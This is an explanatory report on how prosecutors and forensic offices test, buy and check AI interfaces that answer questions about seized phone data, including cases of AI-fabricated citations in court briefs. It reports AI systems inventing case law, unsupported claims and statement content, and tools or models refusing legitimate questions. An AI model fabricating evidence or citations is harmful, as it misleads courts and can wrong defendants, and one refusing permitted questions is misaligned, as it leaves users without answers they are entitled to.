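An office can require an examiner to release certain results before anyone acts on them. Suppose a prosecutor misses 35% of the software's wrong answers and an examiner misses 20%. If whether one misses an error is independent of whether the other does, 7% get past both (0.35 × 0.20). If the examiner reruns the same software and looks at the same screen, the figure could be close to 20%. The requirement also delays action while staff wait for an examiner.

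The rule should apply to accepting an answer as well as to rejecting one. In Catalonia, officials use a program called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. According to Agudo and colleagues, an official who changes its rating needs a second person's approval. They also cite a report that officials disagree with the program only 3.2% of the time. The approval rule may not be the reason for this low rate, but it makes agreeing less work than disagreeing.

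Limiting which questions an interface answers can prevent errors from reaching users. An interface might allow "List every call and message between these numbers" but send "Was A at the shop?" to an examiner. This suits the narrow, tested functions that Hilgert and colleagues recommend. However, prosecutors lose some of the freedom to explore that made the interface attractive, and they may reword a blocked question until the software accepts it.

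The software can also refuse to answer when it lacks the data it needs. VArify matches each name in a question to the most similar name in its database, however poor the match. With a minimum similarity score, it could ask what the user meant when no name is close enough. A forensic interface could replace "no contact found" with "I can't answer this, because the phone contains two messaging apps that I couldn't read." But software can refuse too often, as the Chicago crime-data system did when it rejected legitimate questions. If most phones contain at least one app that the tool can't read, refusing every time would make it useless for questions about contact. Listing those apps beside the search result would avoid this.

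These three rules follow from how the errors arise, which is weaker support than a trial that measured their effect on decisions.

### Whether friction makes people reject good advice

Most of these measures add work, which arguably defeats the purpose of a fast tool, and they may lead people to reject good answers along with bad ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which measures designed to make people think harder, such as making them wait for the AI's explanation, reduced reliance on correct predictions as well as wrong ones. Participants performed best under the conditions they liked and trusted least, so an office that adopts such measures can expect complaints.

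But people don't always become more suspicious of all advice. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, pay and feedback made people reject more wrong answers and follow slightly more right ones. In the traffic-light trial, overall scores rose even though half the recommendations were correct, so any harm from rejecting good advice was smaller than the benefit of rejecting bad advice. Both measures gave people information or a reason to think, which simply delaying an answer does not.

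When a measure does make people reject good advice, the result depends on how good they are without the tool. Take the earlier example of a tool that is right 85% of the time, and suppose a new rule raises the resistance rate from 65% to 85% but lowers the correction rate from 64% to 54%. For every 100 questions:

| User's right answers alone | Right answers saved by the rule | Corrections lost because of it | Net effect |
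|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.8 | 3.4 | −1.6 |
| 95 | 2.9 | 0.4 | +2.4 |

The objection is therefore correct for a weak user with a fairly accurate tool, if all mistakes matter equally. But in criminal cases, following a false lead may put an innocent person in prison, which is worse than the delay that missing a useful lead may cause. An office might reasonably accept rejecting a few more useful leads to make fewer false accusations.

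The extra time is also easier to justify for some answers than for others. Having to write down her own view before every search would waste much of a prosecutor's day, but doing so before she relies on a summary to charge someone might take half an hour.

### The measures compared

| Measure | Effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Better first judgments (66% right against 37%), but no clear improvement in final decisions | Moderate: two randomised experiments with members of the public |
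| Accuracy figure and traffic light | Diagnostic reasoning scores 7.6 points higher | Moderate: one randomised trial with 72 physicians and planted errors |
| Pay and immediate feedback | Rejection of wrong answers up from 20% to 42%, with no loss of good advice | Moderate for puzzles, weak for legal work |
| General AI training | Physicians still followed flawed advice after 20 hours | Weak: no untrained group for comparison |
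| Encountering fabricated citations | Students who had done so reported more checking | Very weak: a survey that can't show cause |
| Experience in the subject | Smaller loss of accuracy from wrong suggestions, but still a large one | Moderate: 27 radiologists and a simulated AI |
| Explanations that are easy to check | Less over-reliance on hard tasks | Good for mazes, uncertain for professional work |
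| Dashboard instead of chat | No significant difference in average accuracy, though chat lost ground on harder tasks | Moderate for accuracy, none for resisting wrong answers |
| Evidence before the answer, as in VArify | Users traced some errors to their source | Weak: six users and no comparison group |
| Examiner release, question limits and refusals | Should stop some errors before anyone acts on them | Indirect: based on how the errors arise |

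## Testing a tool before an office adopts it

Courts increasingly expect people who use AI to know what their tools can and can't do. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams examined the rules, policies, ethics opinions and training materials on AI that apply in New York's courts, and found that they depend on evidence nobody has. These documents tell users to understand a tool's limits, check its output and take responsibility for what they file. Legal educators advise lawyers to ask whether a tool has a known error rate, and a playbook for legal-aid organisations tells them to establish error rates themselves. But the state bar association acknowledges that independent studies and benchmarks aren't available.

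Williams argues that institutions have filled this gap with procedures such as written policies, training and human review. For example, approval by the New York courts' technology division means that a tool is safe to run, not that it suits a particular task. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case in Mississippi, a lawyer filed hallucinated material even though the firm's policy required independent verification of AI output. Williams blames the policy for not specifying how much verification the tool and task required. But the lawyer may have ignored the policy, and an error rate wouldn't have prevented that.

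Rule-makers can reply that review duties are needed whatever the error rates. A lawyer can't tell from an error rate, which is measured over thousands of answers, whether the one in front of her is right. Somebody has to be accountable to the court for a false statement, even if only one in 1,000 of the tool's statements is false. Models also change every few months, so courts that waited for settled error rates might never issue a rule.

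This is a good argument for requiring review, but it doesn't show that review works. A head of office can keep the review requirement and also measure how often the tool is wrong and how often her staff notice the errors.

### What police and forensic bodies have published

She won't find these figures for a phone-evidence interface in published evaluations, many of which report speed instead. *Quality Matters hits 100th edition* (Forensic Capability Network, 2024) reports, as the headline result of a study on dummy data, that software found threatening and abusive messages up to 21 times faster than people. *AI assistant "Cecil" could save police 23,000 hours a year, trial finds* (Horton, 2025) reports a modelled saving of 23,000 hours a year from a trial of an assistant that gives Humberside Police officers procedural guidance.

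Speed can be a misleading measure of success. In *Don't Let AI Do the Policing*, Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop their research project held with British police chiefs and the Home Office. They warn that officers may work faster because they accept a tool's output uncritically.

The College of Policing's *Review and process evaluation of AI digital investigation tools* notes that police forces' own evaluations mostly suggest productivity gains, and that future decisions need more robust evidence. The College planned to finish that review in April 2026. Its *Evaluation of AI assistants for policing*, due in March 2026, was to compare the accuracy of several assistants. The College doesn't appear to have published results from either project.

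Some bodies have published less flattering findings. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence*, assessed software that drafts witness statements from Hertfordshire Constabulary's interviews with domestic abuse victims. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that the first version's statements were on average less readable than officers' statements, and that the software sometimes invented content. The Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* describes how the department responded to an independent test of police face-matching software by buying a new algorithm and having that tested too. The department has also published the report of the original test. Public bodies can therefore publish such tests, but neither product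 answers questions about a seized phone.

### Questions and closed cases

Forensic examiners already have a model for testing new methods. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Method validation in digital forensics*, guidance for England and Wales, describes validation as showing that a method is fit for a specific purpose and that people understand its limitations. For an interface, the purpose is to answer staff's questions. An office can collect these by recording everything its lawyers ask examiners for a month or two, then adding rare questions with serious consequences, such as whether a phone contains anything that helps the accused.

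The test evidence should resemble ordinary cases. *Policy Central* (2026) illustrates this with a tool that looks for conflicts between police policies. In a test set with unusually many conflicts, the tool flagged 57 possible conflicts, of which 23 were real, a precision of 40%. If real conflicts were ten times rarer, it would find about two and still raise 34 false alarms, so its precision would fall to about 6%. An office that tests a search for drug messages only on dealers' phones could overestimate the search's precision in the same way.

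The office then needs *closed cases*, sets of evidence for which an examiner has established the right answers in advance. The examiner should work from the raw data or a second forensic program, not from the underlying tool's output. Staff can make a closed case by exchanging scripted messages on spare phones. They can include the traps from the robbery case, such as a second number, a message that falls on the next day in UTC and an app the tool can't decode.

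Scripted phones are the best test for omissions because somebody knows everything that should be on them. But they are tidier than real phones, and participants in Ogbonna and colleagues' workshop warned that clean synthetic data can hide errors. Phones from finished cases contain real slang and clutter, but the law doesn't always allow their reuse. Puhani and colleagues plan to test their police search tool on emails from the collapsed company Enron because German law restricts real investigative data to operational use.

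Checking a tool's answers against a list of expected facts isn't enough, because the answers can also contain unsupported claims. In *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) had Gemini, Llama and Qwen write reports on two sets of phone data. For one of these, a public dataset, the researchers set 27 facts that a report should contain, and all three reports contained all 27. But when they split the reports into individual claims, they found that the evidence didn't support 125 of the 547.

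### Questions the data can't answer

The test should include some questions that can't be answered from the data. In the robbery case, for example, the phone data can't show who was holding the phone at 8:10 p.m. or whether it was inside the shop at 9. The tool's answer should state that the question can't be answered from the data and give the reason, such as the 1,500-metre radius of the location fix.

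Das and colleagues' other case was a similar test, using data from an old LG phone. Reviewers had decided that the data supported no reportable findings, but the three models still made 65 claims about it. The evidence didn't support 38 of them and contradicted one. The researchers designed this as an extreme stress test, so the proportion of unsupported claims would probably be lower in ordinary work.

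Sometimes the interface doesn't supply the data needed to answer a question. *Kierston & KierstonBench* (2026), which tests models on investigative questions about a simulated version of Allentown, Pennsylvania, records gaps in the evidence for each type of question. It marks one type, classifying conversations, as a gap because the interface doesn't supply the message history. An office should record such gaps too, so that it doesn't blame the model for data the interface didn't supply. It should also count how often the tool refuses questions it could have answered, since a tool that always replied that the data was insufficient would pass this part of the test.

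### Why consistency needs its own test

An interface can answer a question correctly during the test and wrongly a week later. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of inconsistency with 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in 136 groups of four similar questions. The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try. Their average fell to an estimated 86% when a model had to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers.

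If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of failing, a model would get 16 right in a row only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The 18 models tested did better because their failures clustered on particular questions. Across these models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got right only sometimes. Repeating a question exposes only the inconsistent failures.

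Rephrasing matters because a small change can turn a right answer into a wrong one. When one of the top 12 models failed in a group of four questions, it usually failed only one of them. A test with one version of each question could easily have missed that failure.

Single-try scores can also make products look more alike than they are. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 29.4 points behind when every answer had to be right, partly because it refused some questions. These exact figures won't apply to forensic work, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had already failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

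An office could take 40 of its test questions, write four versions of each and ask every version four times, each time in a fresh session, for a total of 640 answers. The office should report the share of questions that the tool got right all 16 times, alongside the tool's ordinary accuracy.

### How many questions are enough

The number of questions depends on the expected error rate *p* and how precisely the office wants to know it. For 95% confidence:

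questions = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / margin²

To estimate an error rate near 8% to within 3 percentage points, the office needs to test the tool on about 314 questions (1.96² × 0.08 × 0.92 / 0.03²). If the tool gets 25 of them wrong, its true error rate is probably between 5% and 11%. If it gets four wrong out of only 50, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 19%.

Repeats and rewordings don't count towards the 314, because they test the same facts. Questions about the same phone also count for less than questions about different phones, since one unlinked number can spoil several answers. The usual correction multiplies the total by:

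1 + (questions per phone − 1) × correlation

If an office asks ten questions per phone and errors on the same phone have a modest correlation of 0.1, it needs 1.9 times as many questions as it would if errors were independent, or about 600 on 60 phones. Few offices could build a test set that large alone. Williams criticises local tests for being small, unshared and impossible to compare, and pooling test questions would help with all three problems. Ogbonna and colleagues recommend a shared national collection of anonymised or synthetic test data.

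Using a language model to grade the answers would save time, but the grader also needs testing. In *From Weapons to Events* (2026), a study of AI for policing, a model used as a judge agreed with people on 96 of 100 items. It wrongly accepted one of the 25 items that people had judged unsupported, or 4%, but with so few items the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 0.7% to 19.5%.

### Grading errors by severity

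An 8% error rate might consist of misspelled names or missed alibis. One participant in Ogbonna and colleagues' workshop pointed out that the wrong 5% of a transcript could be the difference between a confession and something innocuous. The researchers recommend weighting errors by the harm they could do. A simple scale is enough:

| Grade | Meaning | Example from the robbery case |
|---|---|---|
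| Critical | Could change a charge, a plea or what the defence is told | "A did not contact B", or a summary that omits the calendar entry about the move |
| Serious | Misleads the investigation, but a routine step would probably correct it | The call of 12 May appears under the wrong date |
| Minor | Doesn't affect any decision | A misspelled nickname |

Two people should grade each answer separately, without knowing which product generated it. They should judge its content, not its style. In *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making*, Lee, Kim and Kim found that older commercial models scored relatively well for readability on police questions but fell well short of reference answers on factual accuracy.

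The office should decide what error rates it will accept before it sees any results, because staff who already like a product may tolerate a poor score. It might set a limit of 10% for all errors and 1% for critical ones. A test of 314 questions with no critical errors only just meets the second limit, because by the rule of dividing 3 by the sample size, the true rate could still be about 1%.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

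The tool's error rate is only half of the calculation. The number of wrong answers that reach a case file also depends on the *catch rate*, the share that staff notice and reject:

errors in the file = answers × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

If 80 of 1,000 answers are wrong and reviewers catch 65%, they stop 52 and 28 reach the file. The physicians in the CORA study supply a plausible range of catch rates:

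| Catch rate | When physicians resisted wrong advice at this rate | Errors caught | Errors in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | No citation seemed to support it | 74 | 6 |
| 65% | All wrong advice | 52 | 28 |
| 35% | At least one citation seemed to support it | 28 | 52 |

An office that tests its staff on crude mistakes might find that they catch 92% and expect six errors in the file. If the tool's real mistakes come with convincing citations, the file could contain 52 errors. Prosecutors asking about an unfamiliar phone may catch fewer errors than these physicians did.

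The catch rate can matter as much as the choice of product. If a tool made half as many errors, but they were so convincing that reviewers caught only 35% of them, 26 would still end up in the file. That is only two fewer than the 28 from the less accurate tool with a 65% catch rate.

To measure the rate, an examiner can alter some answers from the closed cases and give them to staff as ordinary work, with the usual time and access to the records. Most of the planted errors should look well supported. One might cite a real message that doesn't prove the claim, and another might omit the calendar entry but describe everything else correctly. Software is already better at catching errors that are easier to spot. Williams cites a test in which citation checkers reliably caught nonexistent cases but not misrepresentations of real ones.

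Errors should be about as common in the test as in real use, because staff who find one in every second answer will become unusually suspicious. Twenty people could each review 25 answers, of which two are wrong. If they catch 26 of the 40 planted errors, the catch rate is 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 78%. At those rates, the office with 80 wrong answers would miss between 18 and 40 of them, and they would remain in the file. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because some people will be better at catching errors than others.

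The office should also count the correct answers that staff reject. If the tool gives 920 correct answers in every 1,000 and staff reject 5% of them, they lose 46 useful answers. Staff should know that the office runs such tests, and nobody should plant an error in a live case.

A tool that passes can move to a limited trial. Ogbonna and colleagues suggest starting with less sensitive crimes, such as shoplifting, before using a tool on sexual offences.

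### What the contract should secure

An office has the most bargaining power before it signs, so it should ask for the following terms then.

The product should log each question, the query or function calls it produced, the records they returned, the answer, the user, the time and the software version. The office needs to be able to export these logs and keep them after the contract ends. According to Forensic Focus' *Managing GenAI Risk In Police Investigations*, an agency may be unable to submit evidence if it hasn't preserved the prompts and drafts. Williams reports that New York's courts already keep the prompts of judges and court staff as records open to audit and disclosure.

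The vendor should give notice before it changes the model, its settings, its instructions or the parsers that decode apps. The model's name doesn't reliably show which model is running. Before Kelly and colleagues ran their evaluation, Google had retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and was sending requests for it to a newer model. Settings can also affect accuracy. Gemini 4 Carbon's score for getting every answer right rose from 63% to 81% when it was set to reason for longer, and a vendor could save money by lowering that setting without changing the model's name.

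Some software licences forbid customers to publish performance results. An office should refuse such a clause, because other offices need the results and a court may ask for them. The office can publish its methods and scores but keep most of the questions private, so that vendors can't tune their products to the test. Kelly and colleagues did this, keeping 432 of their 544 questions private.

**Retesting after updates.** The office should be able to run its test on a new version before staff use it, and keep the old version until then. Reusing the same questions makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose that, on a 314-question test, the new version gets 12 questions wrong that the old one got right, and two right that the old one got wrong. The error rate has risen by only about 3 percentage points, which two separate sets of questions couldn't reliably distinguish from chance. But if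 the update had made no difference, a split at least this lopsided would occur only about 1% of the time. The contract should let the office suspend the tool without penalty if a new version fails.

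## Duties of a lawyer who relies on the output

A lawyer who signs a document is responsible for its contents, no matter how carefully her office tested the tool she used. Courts and professional bodies have mostly applied existing duties to AI. A lawyer must be competent, must not mislead the court and must supervise the people who work for her. These duties don't specify how thoroughly a lawyer must check a tool's output.

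### Before signing

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, is the main national guidance in the United States. It is advisory because each state sets its own rules of conduct. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task, and she may need to check less when she uses AI to generate ideas. Before filing anything in court, she must review the output and correct its errors, including misstatements of fact, misleading arguments and omitted controlling legal authority. Managers must set clear AI policies and make sure staff are trained.

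The opinion doesn't always require a lawyer to repeat the software's work. In one of its examples, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise a large number of contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all if she has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set and found them accurate. This is reasonable for many commercial tasks. But if she checks 50 summaries and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 6% (3 / 50), or 60 wrong summaries in the next 1,000. A prosecutor looking for the one message that clears the accused needs a much lower error rate.

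New York's rule, 22 NYCRR Part 161, took effect on 1 June 2026 and covers civil and criminal cases. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) states that lawyers may use AI to prepare court papers and shouldn't have to disclose it. Under a more demanding model rule, which each court can choose to adopt, lawyers should understand their tool's capabilities and limitations. They must also review each paper carefully and independently ensure that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. By signing, a lawyer certifies that she has done this and that the paper contains no such fabrications.

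The model rule doesn't cover much of what a prosecutor does with a forensic tool. In the robbery case, it would apply to a brief that relied on the software's answer about A and B. It wouldn't apply to her decision to charge A. Nor would it apply to the software's report if she offered it as evidence, because Part 161 excludes evidence. The rule also covers fabrications but not omissions, so she could honestly certify a brief that left out A's calendar entry about helping B move.

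### What more prosecutors owe

American prosecutors have duties that other lawyers don't. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.8, they must not pursue a charge that they know lacks probable cause, and they must tell the defence about evidence that tends to show innocence. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors have a constitutional duty to disclose important favourable evidence, whether or not they act in good faith. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), it extended the duty to evidence known only to the police. It is less clear whether police "know" about an unread message on a phone in their custody. But a prosecutor who trusted a faulty search in good faith could still have breached the duty.

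Courts also expect more candour from prosecutors, partly because busy judges tend to trust them. Santina, White and colleagues (2026), in *Petitioner's Reply in Support of Motion for Sanctions and Proposed Order*, quote a California disciplinary court that held prosecutors to "an elevated standard of candor and impartiality".

Prosecution services in Britain have published principles for AI, but little on how to check an answer. *How the CPS will use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) in England and Wales, promises ethical use in general terms. The CPS's *Correspondence Drafting Tool* is more specific. Staff must review every draft letter in full, and the service doesn't use the tool to make decisions. In Scotland, the Crown Office and Procurator Fiscal Service (COPFS, 2025) bars staff from using unapproved AI tools or letting AI make decisions. Staff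 remain accountable for their work, and a qualified person checks AI output "where necessary", which leaves the person who wants to save time to decide when a check is needed.

### Nevada County, California

The best-documented failure by prosecutors took place in Nevada County, California. Many of the details come from Santina and colleagues, who represent one of the defendants and are asking the court for sanctions, but the district attorney's office has since admitted the central facts.

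On 8 August 2025, a prosecutor filed a brief opposing Kalen Turner's request to exclude evidence. The brief contained quotations that don't appear in any case. The judge noticed and raised the problem on 28 August with Lydia Stuart, second-in-command of the prosecutor's office. The office asked to withdraw the brief that day. Stuart says that the office also immediately warned staff not to rely on AI and that supervisors told them to check their earlier filings.

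A week later, another prosecutor, Madison Maxwell, filed a brief arguing that Kyle Kjoller should stay in jail before his trial. Jenner & Block's *California Courts Send Clear Message* reports that three of the eight cases the brief cited didn't exist and three others contained nothing like what it attributed to them. The citation for one nonexistent case belonged to a decision about whether a butter knife is a deadly weapon. Maxwell had verified the brief under penalty of perjury. She also filed faulty briefs opposing mental health diversion, which offers treatment in place of prosecution, for Taylor McGrath and Alvin Mosley.

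| Case | Brief filed | Who found the errors | Time until the office fully corrected the brief or asked to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner | 8 August | The judge, 28 August | Same day |
| McGrath | 13 August | Defence lawyers, 30 October | 67 days |
| Kjoller | 4 September | Defence lawyers, 17 September | 163 days |
| Mosley | 11 September | Defence lawyers, 12 November | 64 days |

When Kjoller's lawyers asked for sanctions, Stuart first told his public defender that the cases were real lower-court decisions, then that Maxwell had confused them with real civil cases. Maxwell said she had been working too fast with several browser tabs open, according to the Daily Journal's *Prosecutor accused of AI hallucinations in habeas brief*. In her call to the public defender, Stuart also suggested that the defence had acted unethically by raising the possibility of AI errors. She says she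 was only noting a general principle about unfounded motions. After the appeals court refused sanctions, she warned the defence by email that similar motions in future "may warrant closer scrutiny". Santina and colleagues describe her warnings as a threat and point out that her declaration to the court doesn't address that part of the email.

In November, District Attorney Jesse Wilson admitted that AI had caused errors in the Turner brief but blamed human error for others, as the ABA Journal's *1 prosecution brief had AI hallucinations, but other issues were human error* reports. The office adopted an AI policy that month. It also filed amended briefs for McGrath and Mosley and told the court it had corrected the errors, but some remained until January, which brought the number of faulty briefs to six.

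The state appeals court had twice refused to impose sanctions. On 14 January 2026, the California Supreme Court ordered the appeals court to make the office explain why it shouldn't be sanctioned, and allowed the appeals court to appoint a referee to hear evidence (At the Lectern's *Supreme Court orders sanctions hearing about DA's alleged AI briefing* (2026)). In February, the office admitted that AI-generated errors had affected four cases, and that the Kjoller brief had "all the markings" of them. According to The Sacramento Bee's *Northern California Courts Grappling With AI-Generated Errors*, the office had removed one prosecutor from casework, trained its staff and started using AI from a legal research company. The office also reported that an audit of 18 months of briefs had found only minor citation problems elsewhere. Santina and colleagues object that the office didn't explain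 how it had done the audit or identify the briefs.

*AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (Johnson, 2026), published by the news site CalMatters, describes Maxwell's account in a sworn declaration in August. Maxwell joined the office in July 2024, her first job after law school. She said that Stuart had urged prosecutors to use AI although the office had no policy or training on it, and that junior lawyers often worked with little or no oversight. She said she had used AI to edit her documents without knowing that it could insert nonexistent cases. She also said that a supervisor had refused to let her report the mistakes and apologise immediately. She attributed some errors to her own drafting or to illness, and said she couldn't tell which errors had which cause.

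Her declaration argues against sanctioning her, so she has a reason to blame her managers. It is also hard to reconcile with her earlier denials that she had used AI, and with the office's statement that the faulty filings predated its adoption of AI research tools. Days after the declaration, the appeals court appointed a judge to consider sanctions, according to Johnson. But Civil Rights Corps, the non-profit representing Kjoller, writes in *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations* that the court announced that it intended to appoint a referee to take evidence and make findings of fact. No findings appear to be public yet.

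Nobody opened the cited cases before filing, whatever the referee decides about the managers. The judge's warning and the office's message to staff didn't prevent another false brief a week later. Maxwell's explanation also points to a risk that careful lawyers can miss, which is that AI may change citations when it polishes a text. A lawyer who uses AI this way after checking her citations has to check them again.

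### Kenosha County, Clayton County and eastern North Carolina

In February 2026, a judge in Kenosha County, Wisconsin, sanctioned the district attorney over a brief with false citations. The district attorney had used AI without disclosing it, which violated the court's policy. The judge also dismissed the charges against the two defendants because the evidence was too weak, not because of the AI use. The district attorney heads the office and filed the brief himself, so a rule requiring a supervisor to approve AI-assisted work might not have helped.

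In Clayton County, Georgia, a prosecutor's filings in a murder case cited cases that didn't exist. She also drafted the order refusing the defendant a new trial, which contained false citations. Neither she nor the trial judge caught the false citations, and the judge's signature on the order made them look more reliable. Justices of the Georgia Supreme Court raised the problem at a hearing in March 2026. The court later suspended the prosecutor from practising before it for six months and sent the case back for a new order.

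In a civil case about military health insurance in the Eastern District of North Carolina, a federal government lawyer filed a brief containing invented quotations. The plaintiff, a retired military lawyer representing himself, discovered them. The government lawyer first said he had filed an unfinished draft by mistake, and only later acknowledged using AI. His first explanation hid the tool's role, which made it harder for the court to know what else in the brief needed checking. He has since left the office.

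### Why false citations are the easy case

Anyone with a legal database can check a citation. Outsiders found the errors in all six Nevada County briefs this way before the office did, although the office had told its staff to check.

A false citation can go unnoticed in a document that outsiders don't see. In April 2026, a senior prosecutor in England decided to continue prosecuting a boy for an offence he allegedly committed when he was 11. Her written record of the decision cited a nonexistent case three times. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The boy's lawyers discovered the false citation only after the Crown Prosecution Service disclosed the record in October. The High Court called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the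 error hadn't changed the outcome. The Guardian understands that the citation came from an AI answer to an internet search.

A wrong forensic answer can be much harder to find than either kind of false citation. Suppose the prosecutor in the robbery case writes that A did not contact B. No public database lists A's calls, so a judge can't look them up. The defence can check only if it has the phone data and the time to search it, and A might plead guilty before anyone checks. In the New Mexico appeal with invented testimony, outsiders could at least compare the brief with the trial record.

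Statements can also mislead without containing anything false. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes an English case in which a police officer gave Microsoft Copilot a transcript of a victim's interview and asked for a statement that would make a judge weep and lead to the highest sentence. Prosecutors relied on the statement at the sentencing hearing. It drew on what the victim had said, so someone checking its facts against the transcript might have found little wrong. A prosecutor who receives such a statement needs to ask how the police wrote it.

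In August 2026, police forces in England and Wales were told to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal cases, including preparing court statements (Police Professional, *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*, 2026). The government had announced in July that police would use AI to review and summarise evidence for disclosure (*AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*). According to an article published by SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the reforms will for the first time officially allow prosecutors to identify relevant and disclosable material without human review. If the software wrongly sets aside a message that helps the accused, a lawyer may have no document to check and no obvious reason to look for one.

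### What the count of cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in France, maintains a public database of court cases involving false material generated by AI. It included more than 800 cases from the United States by April 2026, according to The Sacramento Bee, and more than 130 from California by August, according to CalMatters. Since a record $10,000 fine against a Los Angeles-area lawyer in 2025, California judges have fined 19 other lawyers and people representing themselves.

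These figures show that the problem is widespread, but they don't measure the share of AI-assisted filings that contain errors, and they miss errors that no court has identified. In late November 2025, the ABA Journal reported that the database contained only one case involving prosecutors, from Israel, although Nevada County had already filed all six of its faulty briefs by then. The database mostly records false citations, so it provides almost no information about how often AI gives lawyers wrong answers about phones or other technical evidence. A low count of these errors could mean that they are rare or that nobody finds them.

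### Whether lawyers need special rules

Opponents of AI-specific rules argue that lawyers already have a duty not to mislead courts, whatever software they use. New York decided not to require disclosure for this reason. After a consultation in England and Wales, the Civil Justice Council similarly found professional duties sufficient for documents that name the lawyer responsible for them, according to Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI*. Respondents to the consultation disagreed about whether witness statements need further safeguards.

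Lawyers disagree about how much even New York's model rule changes. The New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts* describes Part 161 as largely reflecting existing duties, while Mondaq's *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same* reads the proposed version as expanding the duty to check for errors. The difference is small. A lawyer's signature certifies her belief after a reasonable inquiry under the older New York rule, but under the model rule it certifies that the paper contains no fabricated material. A lawyer who made a reasonable check but missed one invented case could therefore satisfy the older rule and still break the model rule.

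A bill pending in New York would require lawyers to disclose that they used generative AI to draft a court document and to certify that a person had verified it (*New York's Part 161*, Mondaq). The Law Gazette reports that in England, the Court of Appeal asked prosecutors, police chiefs and the committee that writes criminal procedure rules to regulate AI in criminal proceedings. The court made this request after a judge halted a rape trial because the complainant had used AI to prepare for court. Lawyers' professional duties don't directly cover that situation.

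Special rules on AI don't prevent errors by themselves. Kenosha County's court required lawyers to disclose AI use, but its district attorney still filed false citations without mentioning AI. Because the rule made his silence a breach, the judge didn't have to decide whether that silence was misleading. A general statement that a lawyer used AI will also become less useful as more lawyers use it for routine editing.

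Opponents of requiring lawyers to disclose AI use have the better argument on false citations, but a much weaker one on forensic answers. Lawyers have a clear, long-standing duty to read a case before citing it, and a reader can check the citation without knowing which software produced it. But a defence lawyer who reads "A did not contact B" can't tell that the claim came from a search of one phone number unless somebody tells her. A useful rule would require the prosecutor to disclose the question she asked, the search the software ran and any apps it couldn't read, as well as her use of AI.

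## Presenting and challenging the output as evidence

A prosecutor can use an answer from a natural-language interface as a lead to confirm, as grounds for a warrant or charge, or as evidence at trial. American law sets a higher standard for the answer at each stage, but a judge normally examines the software's reliability only at the trial stage, which most cases never reach.

### From lead to warrant to trial

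Police don't need any particular level of proof to follow a lead, so a tip, a hunch or a mistaken answer can start an inquiry, as long as officers had the legal right to search the data. If the software in the robbery case reports that A asked B for a van, an officer can read the message and find out whether B hired one that week.

A warrant or charge requires probable cause. For a search warrant, this means a fair probability that police will find evidence of a crime in a particular place. A judge usually decides from an officer's sworn statement, without hearing from the defence. Most of the Federal Rules of Evidence don't apply to warrant applications or grand juries, so nobody has to establish the software's error rate. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a defendant can later challenge a warrant if the officer made a false statement knowingly or recklessly and the judge needed it to find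 probable cause. An officer who writes "A's phone was at the shop" may have acted neither knowingly nor recklessly if the interface never showed her the 1,500-metre radius.

At trial, evidence must be relevant and authentic, and expert evidence must also be reliable. The prosecution must prove its whole case beyond reasonable doubt.

An output meant only as a lead can become the basis for an arrest when the confirmation isn't independent. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after face-matching software picked out his driving-licence photograph. According to the match report, the result was only a lead and did not amount to probable cause. Detectives then showed a set of photographs, including his, to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on video. She chose Williams, and they used her choice to obtain a warrant. But the software had selected his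 photograph because he resembled the man in the video, so her choice added little. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

A prosecutor could make the same mistake by checking an interface's answer against a timeline she asks that interface to produce. She could also copy the answer into a charging document without the warning that appeared beside it on the screen. If the defendant then pleads guilty, a judge might never ask how the software reached its answer.

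A prosecutor can often avoid presenting the software's answer at trial. If the software finds the message "Can you get the van?", she can present the message itself and have an examiner explain how it was extracted. The software then matters little more than a tip that leads a detective to a witness. But if the answer is "A did not contact B", there is no message to show the jury, so someone has to vouch for the search.

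### Rule 702 and the error rate

Money Laundering News' *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024) explains that, under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, expert testimony must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and be based on reliable methods that were reliably applied to the case. A 2023 amendment made explicit that the party offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements.

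In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court listed four factors for judging whether a method is reliable:

- whether anyone has tested it
- whether it has undergone peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether the relevant scientific community accepts it

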